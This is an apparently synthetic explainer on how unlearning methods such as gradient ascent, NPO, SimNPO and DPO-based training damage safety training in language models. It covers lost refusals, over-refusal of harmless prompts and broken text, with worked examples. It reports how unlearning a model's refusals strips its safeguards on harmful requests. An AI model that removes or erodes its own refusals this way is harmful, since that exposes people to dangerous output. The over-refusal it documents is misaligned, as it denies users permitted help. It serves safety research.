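# How Unlearning Methods Damage Safety Training: Gradient Ascent, Preference Losses and Task Vectors Compared

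## What safety training adds and what unlearning removes

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training. Researchers have developed it for large language models mainly to deal with private records, copyrighted text and dangerous technical knowledge. Most of these models have also gone through safety training, a round of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developers intend. Both procedures adjust the model's weights, so unlearning can alter the behavior that safety training produced. Afterwards the model may answer requests it used to refuse, refuse requests it used to answer, or stop writing coherent text. Most measurements of these effects come from open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters and may not carry over to the leading commercial systems, which are much larger.

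### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*). A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Training uses the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, called the prediction loss, which is small when the model gives the answer a high probability. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer always raises the probability of others.

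A model trained only on web text will often answer a harmful request. Developers combine several techniques to change this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well on a reward built from human judgements. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For harmful requests, the preferred answer is usually a refusal.

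Much of what safety training changes is in the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but this fell to 2.1% when they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also compared the two versions' token probabilities on harmful answers and found the largest differences at the start. These results come from two model families, Llama-2 and Gemma, and newer safety training may affect more of the reply. But in these models at least, an update that shifts the probability of a short opening phrase can change whether the whole reply is safe.

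### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give both as reasons to want unlearning. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also discuss using it to remove knowledge that would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or attack a computer network. They are more hopeful about using unlearning for privacy, because a person's records are identifiable data, whereas a model may be able to rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it still has.

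Unlearning aims to remove the influence of one set of examples, the forget set, while keeping the model's behaviour the same on another, the retain set. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as the search for a model whose output probabilities are as close as possible to those of this retrained model.

Hardly anyone can compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Retraining a large model costs too much, and outside auditors lack the training data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Researchers therefore aim for a model that no longer reproduces the forget set but keeps everything else. To check what it has kept, they compare it with the reference model, a fixed copy made before unlearning. This goal is looser than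 matching a retrained model because it doesn't specify how improbable the forgotten text should become. A model that never saw a text would still give it some ordinary probability, but Wang and colleagues aim to erase as much as possible, which gives no stopping point.

In theory, the retain set contains everything outside the forget set, including the safety training data, so the ideal unlearned model would still refuse harmful requests (unless the refusals themselves were to be forgotten). In experiments, the retain set is a small sample. For example, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, tested seven unlearning methods with TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, as the retain set. Training on such a sample does little to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

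### Three kinds of damage

The most obvious harm is lost refusals. Researchers measure the refusal rate on harmful prompts from collections such as AdvBench (520 instructions) and DoNotAnswer (939 prompts), using a second model to classify the replies. The result depends heavily on which replies the classifier accepts. Earlier unlearning studies counted any reply without harmful content as safe, so blank space, random characters or a remark about the colour of the sky would all pass as good responses to a question about ruining a neighbour's lawn. A model can therefore score better as its replies become less coherent. Zhao and colleagues accept only explicit refusals. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of dangerous scientific requests, makes a related distinction between harmless replies from a model that has the relevant knowledge but withholds it and harmless replies from a model that lacks the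 knowledge. Most of the harmless replies in that study were of the first kind, but this may not hold after unlearning has removed knowledge.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they contain words that sound dangerous. The standard test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person. The unsafe prompts are there to catch models that comply with everything. Human annotators sort replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A companion test, OKTest, adds 300 safe questions built around harmful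 words. Recent work on defending models against jailbreaks, such as *TERM* (2026), still uses both tests.

A model's refusal rate on malicious requests means little without its refusal rate on legitimate ones, and vice versa. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that on cybersecurity test cases its Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. The first result alone would look like a plain improvement.

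The third kind of damage is broken text, meaning repetition, nonsense, or a general loss of ability. One measure is perplexity on ordinary text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. MT-Bench has the model hold short conversations, which a stronger model grades from 1 to 10. Results on these measures can differ sharply. When Zhao and colleagues unlearned harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat by gradient ascent, which raises the prediction loss on the forget set, the average over their other ability tests fell from 51.3 to 47.9, while the MT-Bench score fell from 4.96 to 2.65. Multiple-choice tests require very little writing, so they can miss broken text. But a low MT-Bench score can also have other causes. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to over-refusal,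 in which the model criticises the wording of harmless requests or declines them.

### Three kinds of forget set

Studies of unlearning and safety differ in what they ask the model to forget, and results that look contradictory often come from this.

Some researchers use harmful answers as the forget set to try to make the model safer. Zhao and colleagues used 1,400 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset. After gradient ascent, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused more harmful prompts, but its full-refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts rose from 8% to 98.7%. The forget set contained no refusals. The probability taken from harmful answers may have gone to refusals, which the model had already learned to give, and the shift may then have spread to safe prompts that looked similar to harmful ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, showed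 no comparable gain in safety, which fits this explanation.

Other researchers use refusals as the forget set. A developer might want this for a medical chatbot that has to give advice a general assistant would decline. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, collected a model's own refusals on one topic and unlearned them with negative preference optimization, a bounded relative of gradient ascent. When the topic was general safety, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on that topic fell from 94% to 37%, as intended, but its refusal rate on cybersecurity, which nobody had targeted, also fell from 67% to 10%. Its MMLU score fell only from 59.1 to 58.0, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only checkpoints whose score on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. Still, a model can lose most of its refusals on a topic with almost no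 change in its score on a standard knowledge test.

The largest group of benchmarks uses neutral data, meaning text that is neither a harmful answer nor a refusal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, lists TOFU (invented entities), RWKU (real-world knowledge) and a benchmark built on the Harry Potter books. WMDP, which targets hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity, is an in-between case because its content is dangerous but need not be a reply to a harmful request. With neutral data, the typical worry is that unlearning will make the model produce broken text. In *ShadowBench* (2026), unlearning facts about named entities by gradient ascent raised the general perplexity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 4.7 to 57.5 and cut its accuracy on a sanity check from 100% to 48%. Qwen3-8B held up better, with perplexity rising from 5.0 to 13.1 and accuracy ending at 77%. These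 figures do not directly measure refusals, and a model as damaged as that Llama would be hard to call safe or unsafe in any useful sense.

Whether unlearning makes a model refuse too much or too little can depend on the forget set as much as on the method. Training a model to forget harmful answers tends to make it over-refuse, while training it to forget refusals tends to make it stop refusing requests it should refuse. If the forget set is neutral data, the damage has no obvious direction.

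### Interference to first order

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how an update made for one purpose affects another behaviour. Let the safety loss L be the average prediction loss on refusals of harmful prompts, so that a higher L means less likely refusals. Let g be its gradient, the list of numbers saying how fast L rises as each weight increases. If unlearning changes the weights from θ to θ + u, then for a small update

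L(θ + u) − L(θ) ≈ g · u

where g · u is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This change is the interference. A positive value means that refusals have become less likely.

In a model with only two weights and a safety-loss gradient g = (3, 4), the update u = (0.1, 0) changes the safety loss by 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0 = 0.3. On a single prompt, a rise of 0.3 in the loss multiplies the probability of the refusal by about 0.74, so a refusal with probability 0.90 drops to about 0.67. The update u = (0.08, −0.06) has the same length, 0.1, and moves both weights, but it is at right angles to g. The safety loss therefore changes by 3 × 0.08 − 4 × 0.06 = 0, and refusals stay the same to first order. Because the effect depends on the update's direction, an update can be harmless even if it alters weights that refusals depend on.

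Reversing the first update, to (−0.1, 0), lowers the safety loss by 0.3 and makes refusals of harmful prompts more likely. Predicting over-refusal also requires the gradient of the loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts. If that gradient is (−2, 1), the reversed update raises this loss by 0.2, making those answers less likely.

The idea is older than language-model unlearning. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) used the sign of the inner product of two gradients to tell whether learning one example helps or hurts another. Wang and colleagues apply the same product to unlearning objectives, and Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, use it to measure how hard it is to forget one set of data while keeping another. In their extreme case the two sets are identical, so any step that raises the loss on one raises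 it equally on the other. Unlearning refusals on one topic while keeping the rest is probably close to that extreme, since refusals on different topics use much the same words. One would expect the opposite sign if the forget set were harmful answers, and no particular sign if it were neutral data.

The estimate holds only for small steps, and if safety training has brought L to a minimum, g is zero and the formula predicts no damage from any update. The damage then depends on curvature, or how sharply the loss rises away from the minimum. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for ordinary fine-tuning and argues that a series of updates can start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and then bend into them. Experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) are consistent with this. Harmless fine-tuning data damaged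 safety to a comparable degree even without the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, and the paper concludes that such conflict is sufficient to cause the damage but not necessary. Both papers study fine-tuning rather than unlearning, but an unlearning run is also a long series of small updates and could drift in the same way.

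## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss on its examples. Gradient ascent (GA) computes the same gradient on the forget set and steps the opposite way. If π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y to the prompt x, GA minimizes

L_GA(θ) = average over the forget set of log π_θ(y|x)

which is the prediction loss with its sign flipped. Its gradient is the average gradient of log π_θ(y|x). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain the reasoning behind it: raising the loss on the forget set should roughly undo the training steps the model once took on those examples, and so lead back toward a model trained on the retain set alone. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the GA loss can keep falling for as long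 as the run lasts.

### A push that does not fade

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the token to be forgotten has probability p, a GA step of size η, taken directly on the logits, lowers its logit by η(1 − p) and raises every other token's logit by η times that token's own probability.

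Ordinary training raises the correct token's logit by η(1 − p), which shrinks as the token's probability p approaches 1, so training settles down. GA lowers the logit by the same amount, so its updates are small while the model is still confident in the token and approach their maximum size η as p approaches 0.

Take three tokens with probabilities 0.6 (the one to be forgotten), 0.3 and 0.1, and a step size of 1. The logits change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Both alternatives gain, but the likelier one grows by 47% and the other by only 20%. Repeating the step gives:

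| Steps taken | Forgotten token | Likeliest alternative | Other token | Next push on the forgotten logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

From the third step on, the weakest token loses probability too, although it was never in the forget set. The push on the forgotten token has more than doubled by the time its probability falls to about 1%.

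In a real model the logits all depend on the same billions of weights, so each gradient ascent step also changes weights that produce other text, including refusals. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for a simple linear classifier, the gradient on an already forgotten example keeps a constant size. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem using the gradient of log p, where p is the probability the model gives a token. This gradient is the gradient of p divided by p, so it gives the most weight to tokens the model has already forgotten. The weights therefore keep changing long after the model has forgotten the examples, which is the usual explanation for collapse.

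### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the way the most likely alternative gains probability over the others the squeezing effect. They proved part of it for a softmax classifier in which only the last layer learns. In this setting, training against one class always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other class. The effect on the remaining classes depends on the model's starting point.

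Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a 50-class classifier. When every class started near 0.02, pushing one down spread its lost probability evenly over the others. When a handful of classes held most of the probability and the top one was pushed down, the other likely classes gained and the rest hardly changed. Pushing down a class that started at only about 0.00001 had an odd effect. The top class gained, and every other class lost heavily, including some that had been fairly likely. The target had almost no probability to lose, so the top class's gain came from the other classes.

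Language models usually start out with most of the probability on a few tokens, so squeezing should be strong. Ren and Sutherland looked for it in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters during DPO, which also pushes some answers down. All the kinds of answer they tracked ended up less likely, even the preferred ones, while the log-probability of the model's own top-choice tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). They suggest this could explain why models trained with DPO start repeating themselves, since a model that favours its top token more sharply falls into a loop more easily.

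Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found the effect in unlearning itself. Using Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU's questions about invented authors, they sampled alternative answers from the original model, grouped them by likelihood, and tracked each group during unlearning. GA and negative preference optimization (NPO) both began by raising the probability of the most likely alternatives, which tended to be paraphrases of the forgotten answer.

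Under GA, the model collapsed after this phase, and one answer was just the word "always" repeated. Under NPO, the paraphrases stayed likely. In one example, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still produced a shorter answer stating that the author writes in English. A low probability for the exact text is therefore weak evidence that the fact is gone.

### What this implies for refusals

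The most likely alternative to a stated fact is often the same fact reworded, whereas a safety-trained model's most likely alternative to a harmful answer is usually a refusal. This may explain why training a model to forget harmful answers can make it refuse more, while training it to forget refusals makes it refuse less. This explanation is an inference from the softmax arithmetic, and Ren and Sutherland did not test it.

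Suppose a model's reply to a harmful prompt begins with a refusal with probability 0.90, a harmful answer with probability 0.08, and something else, such as a question back to the user, with probability 0.02. One GA step of size 1 against the harmful opening changes these probabilities to about 0.977, 0.014 and 0.009. Refusal becomes more likely, as intended, but the harmless third option loses more than half its probability. Squeezing is strongest when, as here, GA pushes down a response that is already unlikely. After many such steps, the model would respond to prompts of this kind almost only with refusals.

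If the refusal is what the model is meant to forget, the same step has little effect at first. The refusal's probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, because the push is just 0.10 when the model is this confident. But the push grows with every step, and most of the freed probability goes to the harmful opening. After seven steps, the refusal is at 0.43 and the harmful opening is at 0.52. A check early in the run could easily miss this kind of damage.

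Neither calculation explains why prompts outside the forget set should change. For that one needs the rest of Ren and Sutherland's analysis, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to over-refusal. To first order, the change in a model's output on one prompt after training on another is a product of three factors:

- the push that the loss exerts on the training prompt's logits
- a measure of how similarly the two prompts' logits depend on the weights
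- the softmax on the second prompt, which turns changed logits into changed probabilities.

If the model processes a question about killing a Python process much as it processes one about killing a person, the similarity factor is large, and making the model refuse the question about a person more often will also make it refuse the Python question more often. This would fit the over-refusal that Zhao and colleagues saw after running GA on harmful answers.

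The opposite case also has some support. Mushtaq and colleagues unlearned the model's own refusals, which it was already likely to produce, so the probability taken from them would have gone to its next most likely response, presumably compliance. Refusals share wording, which would help explain why those on cybersecurity became less frequent along with the targeted ones.

The inference holds only early in a run. If GA continues until the model collapses, the model stops producing recognizable refusals or answers. The inference also depends on a refusal being the second most likely response, which may not be true of a model with little safety training.

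### Deriving NPO from DPO

NPO keeps GA's downward push but makes it weaken as the answer is forgotten. Zhang and colleagues derived it from DPO. If y_w is the preferred answer to a prompt and y_l the rejected one, the DPO loss is

L_DPO = −(1/β) · average of log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π_ref is the reference model, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant that controls how quickly the loss responds when the model departs from the reference. A forget set contains answers to reject but none to prefer, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the y_w term. Let r be the forgotten answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. What remains, with the constant in front doubled, is

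L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

As r falls to 0, the loss falls to 0 and can go no lower. GA has no such floor.

In the limit as β goes to 0, NPO has the same gradient as GA. For very small β, r^β is approximately 1 + β log r, so log(1 + r^β) is approximately log 2 + (β/2) log r. Multiplying by 2/β gives (2/β) log 2 + log r. Only log r depends on the current weights, and it differs from the GA loss, log π_θ(y|x), by a constant.

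For any other β, the NPO gradient on each example is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1 and W is 1. As the answer becomes less likely, r and W both shrink toward 0.

Suppose a 50-token answer has β = 0.1 and every token starts at probability 0.5. If each token falls to 0.45, then r = 0.9^50, r^β = 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, and W is about 0.74. If each falls to 0.25, then r^β = 0.5^5 ≈ 0.031 and W is about 0.06, whereas GA would still apply full weight. W depends heavily on answer length because r is a product over all the tokens. For a 5-token answer, the same fall from 0.5 to 0.25 per token leaves W at about 0.83.

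A large β nearly stops training after a small change, while a small β lets it behave like GA for longer. With β = 1, for example, the 50-token answer would already have a weight of about 0.01 when its token probabilities had fallen only to 0.45.

### How fast the two methods drift

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about this difference for binary logistic regression. The theorem assumes that the n inputs in the forget set are linearly independent and nearly orthogonal, with inner products no larger than a constant divided by n. The input norms lie between fixed bounds, and the norm of the starting weight vector has a fixed upper bound. Training uses plain gradient descent on the forget set alone with a fixed step size η, which must be at most 1 for the NPO result.

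After t steps, GA has moved the model a distance between two constant multiples of ηt/√n, so the distance grows linearly with the number of steps. For NPO, the distance lies between two curves of the form C√n · log(1 + cηt/n), which differ only in the constant c, so it grows logarithmically. Once t is large, running ten times as many steps multiplies GA's distance by ten but adds only a roughly fixed amount to NPO's. NPO slows down because W falls exponentially as the model moves away, so each further stretch of the same length takes several times as many steps as the last.

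NPO never stops completely, even in theory. The theorem measures distance by how much the model's scores on the forget examples have changed, so it describes how fast forgetting proceeds but not how other behavior changes. When inputs are nearly at right angles, forgetting one example hardly affects the others, which is very different from the case of refusals that share their opening words.

In practice, training runs generally use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If W shrinks evenly across all the examples, AdamW may offset some of the slowdown, at least over a long training run.

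### The 2024 experiments on TOFU

The experiments that established NPO date from 2024 and used Llama-2-7B-chat, which is now several generations old. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on TOFU, a dataset of question-answer pairs written by GPT-4, with 20 pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors. They then trained it for ten epochs to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers could also train a comparison model that had never seen the forgotten ones.

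They scored forgetting with a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's outputs differ from the comparison model's. A p-value above 0.05 counted as success. This means the test found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that the outputs are the same. On the 1% task, GA reached its best score at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO scored above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with an added loss on the retain set did so while keeping most of the model's general ability.

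GA produced gibberish or repeated words. NPO with the retain loss produced fluent answers about the forgotten authors that followed the usual template but had the wrong details, which is roughly what a model never trained on data about them would produce.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at whichever epoch gave each its best forgetting score. This favors GA, because developers normally lack the retrained comparison model needed to find that epoch. NPO's score levelled off after several epochs, so its result depended much less on stopping at the right time, which is an advantage for anyone worried about damage to safety training.

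The averages hide some losses, though. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, repeated the 5% task on the same model, pairing NPO with a retain loss. GA lowered the overall utility score from 0.62 to 0, while NPO lowered it only to 0.57. But NPO cut the similarity between the model's retain-set answers and the correct ones from 0.98 to 0.47. The utility score fell less because it also averages in questions about real authors and world facts, where NPO did little harm.

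### What SimNPO and other variants changed

Fan and colleagues blamed some of NPO's shortcomings on the reference model. NPO measures forgetting by how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value, regardless of how hard the answer was to forget. They found that NPO came closer to the retrained model on the longer half of the forget set (a score of 0.81) than on the shorter half (0.58). They argue that NPO pushes long answers further than necessary and doesn't push short ones far enough. They also found that most values of W were close to 1 during the first epoch, so NPO behaves much like GA when the model is changing fastest.

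Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the ratio r with the answer's own probability, adjusted for length. With |y| as the number of tokens, the loss is

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ( −(β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) )

An optional margin inside σ is zero by default. The weight on the GA gradient becomes (1/|y|) · 2q^β/(1 + q^β), where q is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Dividing by |y| stops long answers from dominating, and the weight no longer starts at 1 for every example.

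With β = 1, halving every token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the SimNPO weight by 40%, regardless of the answer's length. The same change would cut the NPO weight on a 50-token answer by 94%, even at β = 0.1. A larger β makes the SimNPO weight fall faster.

On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forgetting and NPO scored 0.79, with almost the same utility. SimNPO's advantage was larger on a benchmark built from books: the original model scored 67 for knowledge it was meant to keep, which fell to 24 under NPO but only to 48 under SimNPO. On news articles, the two methods were much closer, at 38 and 40, down from 54.

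Later results are less favourable to SimNPO. Li and colleagues tested NPO and SimNPO on the 10% TOFU task with Llama 3.1 8B, again with a retain loss. SimNPO kept slightly more utility, 0.72 against 0.70. But on their measure of how completely the model had forgotten, where higher is better, SimNPO scored 0.18, while NPO and full retraining both scored 0.57. A method that forgets less usually preserves more utility, which may largely explain SimNPO's small advantage there. The results also depend on how well each method's constants were tuned, so neither this test nor the earlier one settles which method is better.

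Other variants adjust the weight token by token. Wang and colleagues multiply each token's GA gradient by a power of its current probability, so the updates shrink as the model forgets that token. This method, weighted GA, needs no reference model. On the 5% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, they measured how much of the retained material could still be extracted from the model. The score was 0.83 before unlearning, 0.17 after NPO and 0.47 after weighted GA. Weighted GA also removed more of the forget set, but NPO produced a model more similar to a retrained one.

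All of these variants change how strongly each answer or token is pushed, but not the direction of the push. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) instead adds losses on safe answers to the GA loss. These shift the freed probability toward the safe answers, which changes the direction of the update as well as its size.

### Measuring the gradient effect

Wang and colleagues measured how GA and NPO affect data outside the forget set, using a quantity they call the gradient effect. Up to the step size and a change of sign, it is the interference g · u between an unlearning update u and the gradient g of the prediction loss on the data being checked. A negative gradient effect means the loss on that data is rising. An ideal method would have a strongly negative gradient effect on the forget set and a zero or positive one on all other data.

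They tracked this for Llama-2-7B on the 5% TOFU task, over about 60 update steps. For GA, the effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000. The effect on other data followed almost the same curve and was similar in size or larger, so GA harmed what it should have kept about as much as what it was meant to remove. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. The effect then returned toward zero because later steps added little further harm, not because the model was recovering.

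The effect was largest in the early layers, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge, and much smaller in the middle and later layers. The final layer, which produces the logits, also showed a large effect under GA. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer keeps rescaling its outputs to drive the unbounded loss lower.

NPO's values were several orders of magnitude smaller, at most in the tens with β = 1, and they settled much sooner. With β at 1 or 2, the harm to other data was also smaller than the effect on the forget set. However, every unlearning loss in the study had a negative overall effect on other data, and even small effects can add up over a run.

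Wang and colleagues then looked at which examples NPO weights most heavily. The weight W was generally larger for examples whose GA gradient did little damage to other data, which helps explain why NPO preserves more. But some examples that would have produced a lot of unlearning with little damage received small weights, and weights between 0.4 and 0.6 often went to examples that did considerable damage. The researchers measured damage on ordinary text to be retained, not on refusals of harmful prompts, so applying the finding to safety training would require a separate measurement.

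### Whether NPO is safer

NPO has a reputation as the safer method. Mushtaq and colleagues, for instance, chose it for its record against catastrophic forgetting. It is safer with respect to collapse, since the model drifts more slowly and training is easier to stop in time. But there is little mathematical reason to expect NPO to preserve refusals any better than gradient ascent does.

At the first step, r = 1 and W = 1 for every example, so the NPO and GA gradients are identical. With the same step size, the two methods therefore change the likelihood of refusals by the same amount, to first order.

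After that the two methods differ only in a limited way. With a single forget example and very small steps of plain gradient descent, NPO moves the weights along exactly the same path as GA but at a different speed, because its gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a positive number. If both methods run until the answer is a thousand times less likely, they do the same damage to refusals.

With many examples the paths diverge, because W reduces the influence of answers already forgotten, so the others have more influence on the update. This can help, as the gradient-effect measurements suggest. But W depends only on the probability of the forgotten answer, so any protection it gives to refusals or other behavior worth keeping is incidental. Adding a retain loss makes a larger difference, since the retain set's influence grows relative to the forget set's as W shrinks.

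The same reasoning applies if safety training has brought its own loss to a minimum, where first-order interference disappears. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, derived the second-order term for GA. If a step moves the weights by α in the direction d, and the safety loss curves upward in that direction, the loss rises by about (α²/2) · dᵀHd, where H is its matrix of second derivatives. He offers this as the reason GA sharply weakened trained refusals in his experiments, mostly on models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

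NPO's smaller steps reduce total damage only if the run stops before the weights have moved as far as one large step would take them, or if the steps change direction. Damage grows with the square of the step size α, so a step one tenth the size does a hundredth of the damage. But ten such steps in the same direction bring the weights to the same place as one large step, and the total damage is the same.

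Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve unlearning methods in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* and grouped NPO and SimNPO with GA because all three work by driving the model away from its original predictions. On WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, they found that models unlearned with this family of methods often forgot too much and could no longer write sensible replies to questions about the forgotten subject. Multiple-choice scores mostly did not show this problem. Methods that scramble the model's internal representations of the forget set better preserved its ability to write.

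After the same number of steps, NPO will usually have changed the model less than GA and caused less forgetting, so it will look less harmful even if it does just as much harm per unit of forgetting. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal levels of forgetting.

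## Training the model towards a replacement answer

Gradient ascent and NPO make an answer less likely without specifying what the model should write instead. Other methods train the model to give a replacement, such as a refusal, an admission of ignorance or an invented fact. This controls which output becomes more likely as the original answer becomes less likely, but the model may also give the replacement in response to questions that nobody meant it to forget.

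### Supervised "I don't know" training

The simplest method is ordinary fine-tuning with new labels. TOFU pairs each question in the forget set with a random reply from a list of 100 templates, such as "I don't know", and trains on these pairs with the usual prediction loss. As in any ordinary training, the updates shrink as the template becomes likely, so this method avoids the runaway updates of gradient ascent.

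Training towards a replacement answer also leaves much of the old answer in place. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that this training had little effect on the probability of the original answers. They averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. A change to only the first word or two would barely affect that average, so the model may have learned only a new way to begin its reply. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that the model linked certain wordings of a question to the phrase "I don't know" and often failed to use the phrase when the question was reworded.

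The replacement answer spreads easily to similar questions. When Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama-2-7B chat model to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, its answers about the other authors got worse almost as fast as its answers about the forgotten ones, because it gave the replacement answer to most questions about both groups. A retain loss was training it on the correct answers at the same time, but that loss keeps the correct answer likely without directly penalising the replacement answer.

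### DPO with the forgotten answer as the rejected one

DPO can push the old answer down and the replacement up in the same step. Let y_w be the replacement and y_l the forgotten answer, and let r_w and r_l be their current probabilities divided by their probabilities under the reference model. The DPO loss given earlier then becomes

L_DPO = (1/β) · average of log(1 + (r_l / r_w)^β)

and its gradient on each example is

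−W · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)], where W = r_l^β / (r_w^β + r_l^β)

Training steps against this gradient. The first term in the brackets raises the replacement's probability, as supervised training would, and the second lowers the forgotten answer's probability, as GA would. The same weight W multiplies both terms, starting at 1/2 and shrinking as the gap between the answers grows.

The DPO loss depends only on r_l / r_w. This ratio is 0.2 if the replacement becomes five times as likely while the forgotten answer's probability stays the same. It is also 0.2 if the replacement loses half its probability and the forgotten answer loses nine tenths. The loss is the same in both cases, although in the second both answers have become less likely and at least one other answer must have become more likely.

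This can happen because the answers share weights. If each update acted directly on the logits of three one-word answers, only the preferred answer's logit would rise. But a language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector h, which encodes the text so far, and the token's own vector, called its unembedding.

Take a harmful prompt with three possible openings: a polite refusal with unembedding (2, 1), a blunt refusal with (3, 0), and a compliant answer with (−2, 0). The polite refusal is the preferred answer and the blunt one is the rejected answer. If only h can change, a DPO step moves it in the direction (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). The inner products of this direction with the three unembeddings are −1, −3 and 2, so the logits of both refusals fall and that of the compliant answer rises. With β = 1 and a step size of 1, the run goes as follows:

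| Steps taken | Polite refusal (preferred) | Blunt refusal (rejected) | Compliant answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

The loss falls at every step, and the preferred answer goes from slightly more likely than the rejected one to about eight times as likely. But both answers are refusals, and the model's total chance of refusing drops from 90% to 25%. The rejected answer is the more emphatic refusal, so training the model away from it also pushes the model towards compliance.

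If the compliant answer had been rejected instead, a single step of the same size would have reduced its probability almost to zero. The polite refusal's probability would still have fallen from 0.50 to 0.22, but the blunt refusal would have gained what it lost.

### When refusal training lowered the refusal rate

The preferred answer's probability can fall during such training, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

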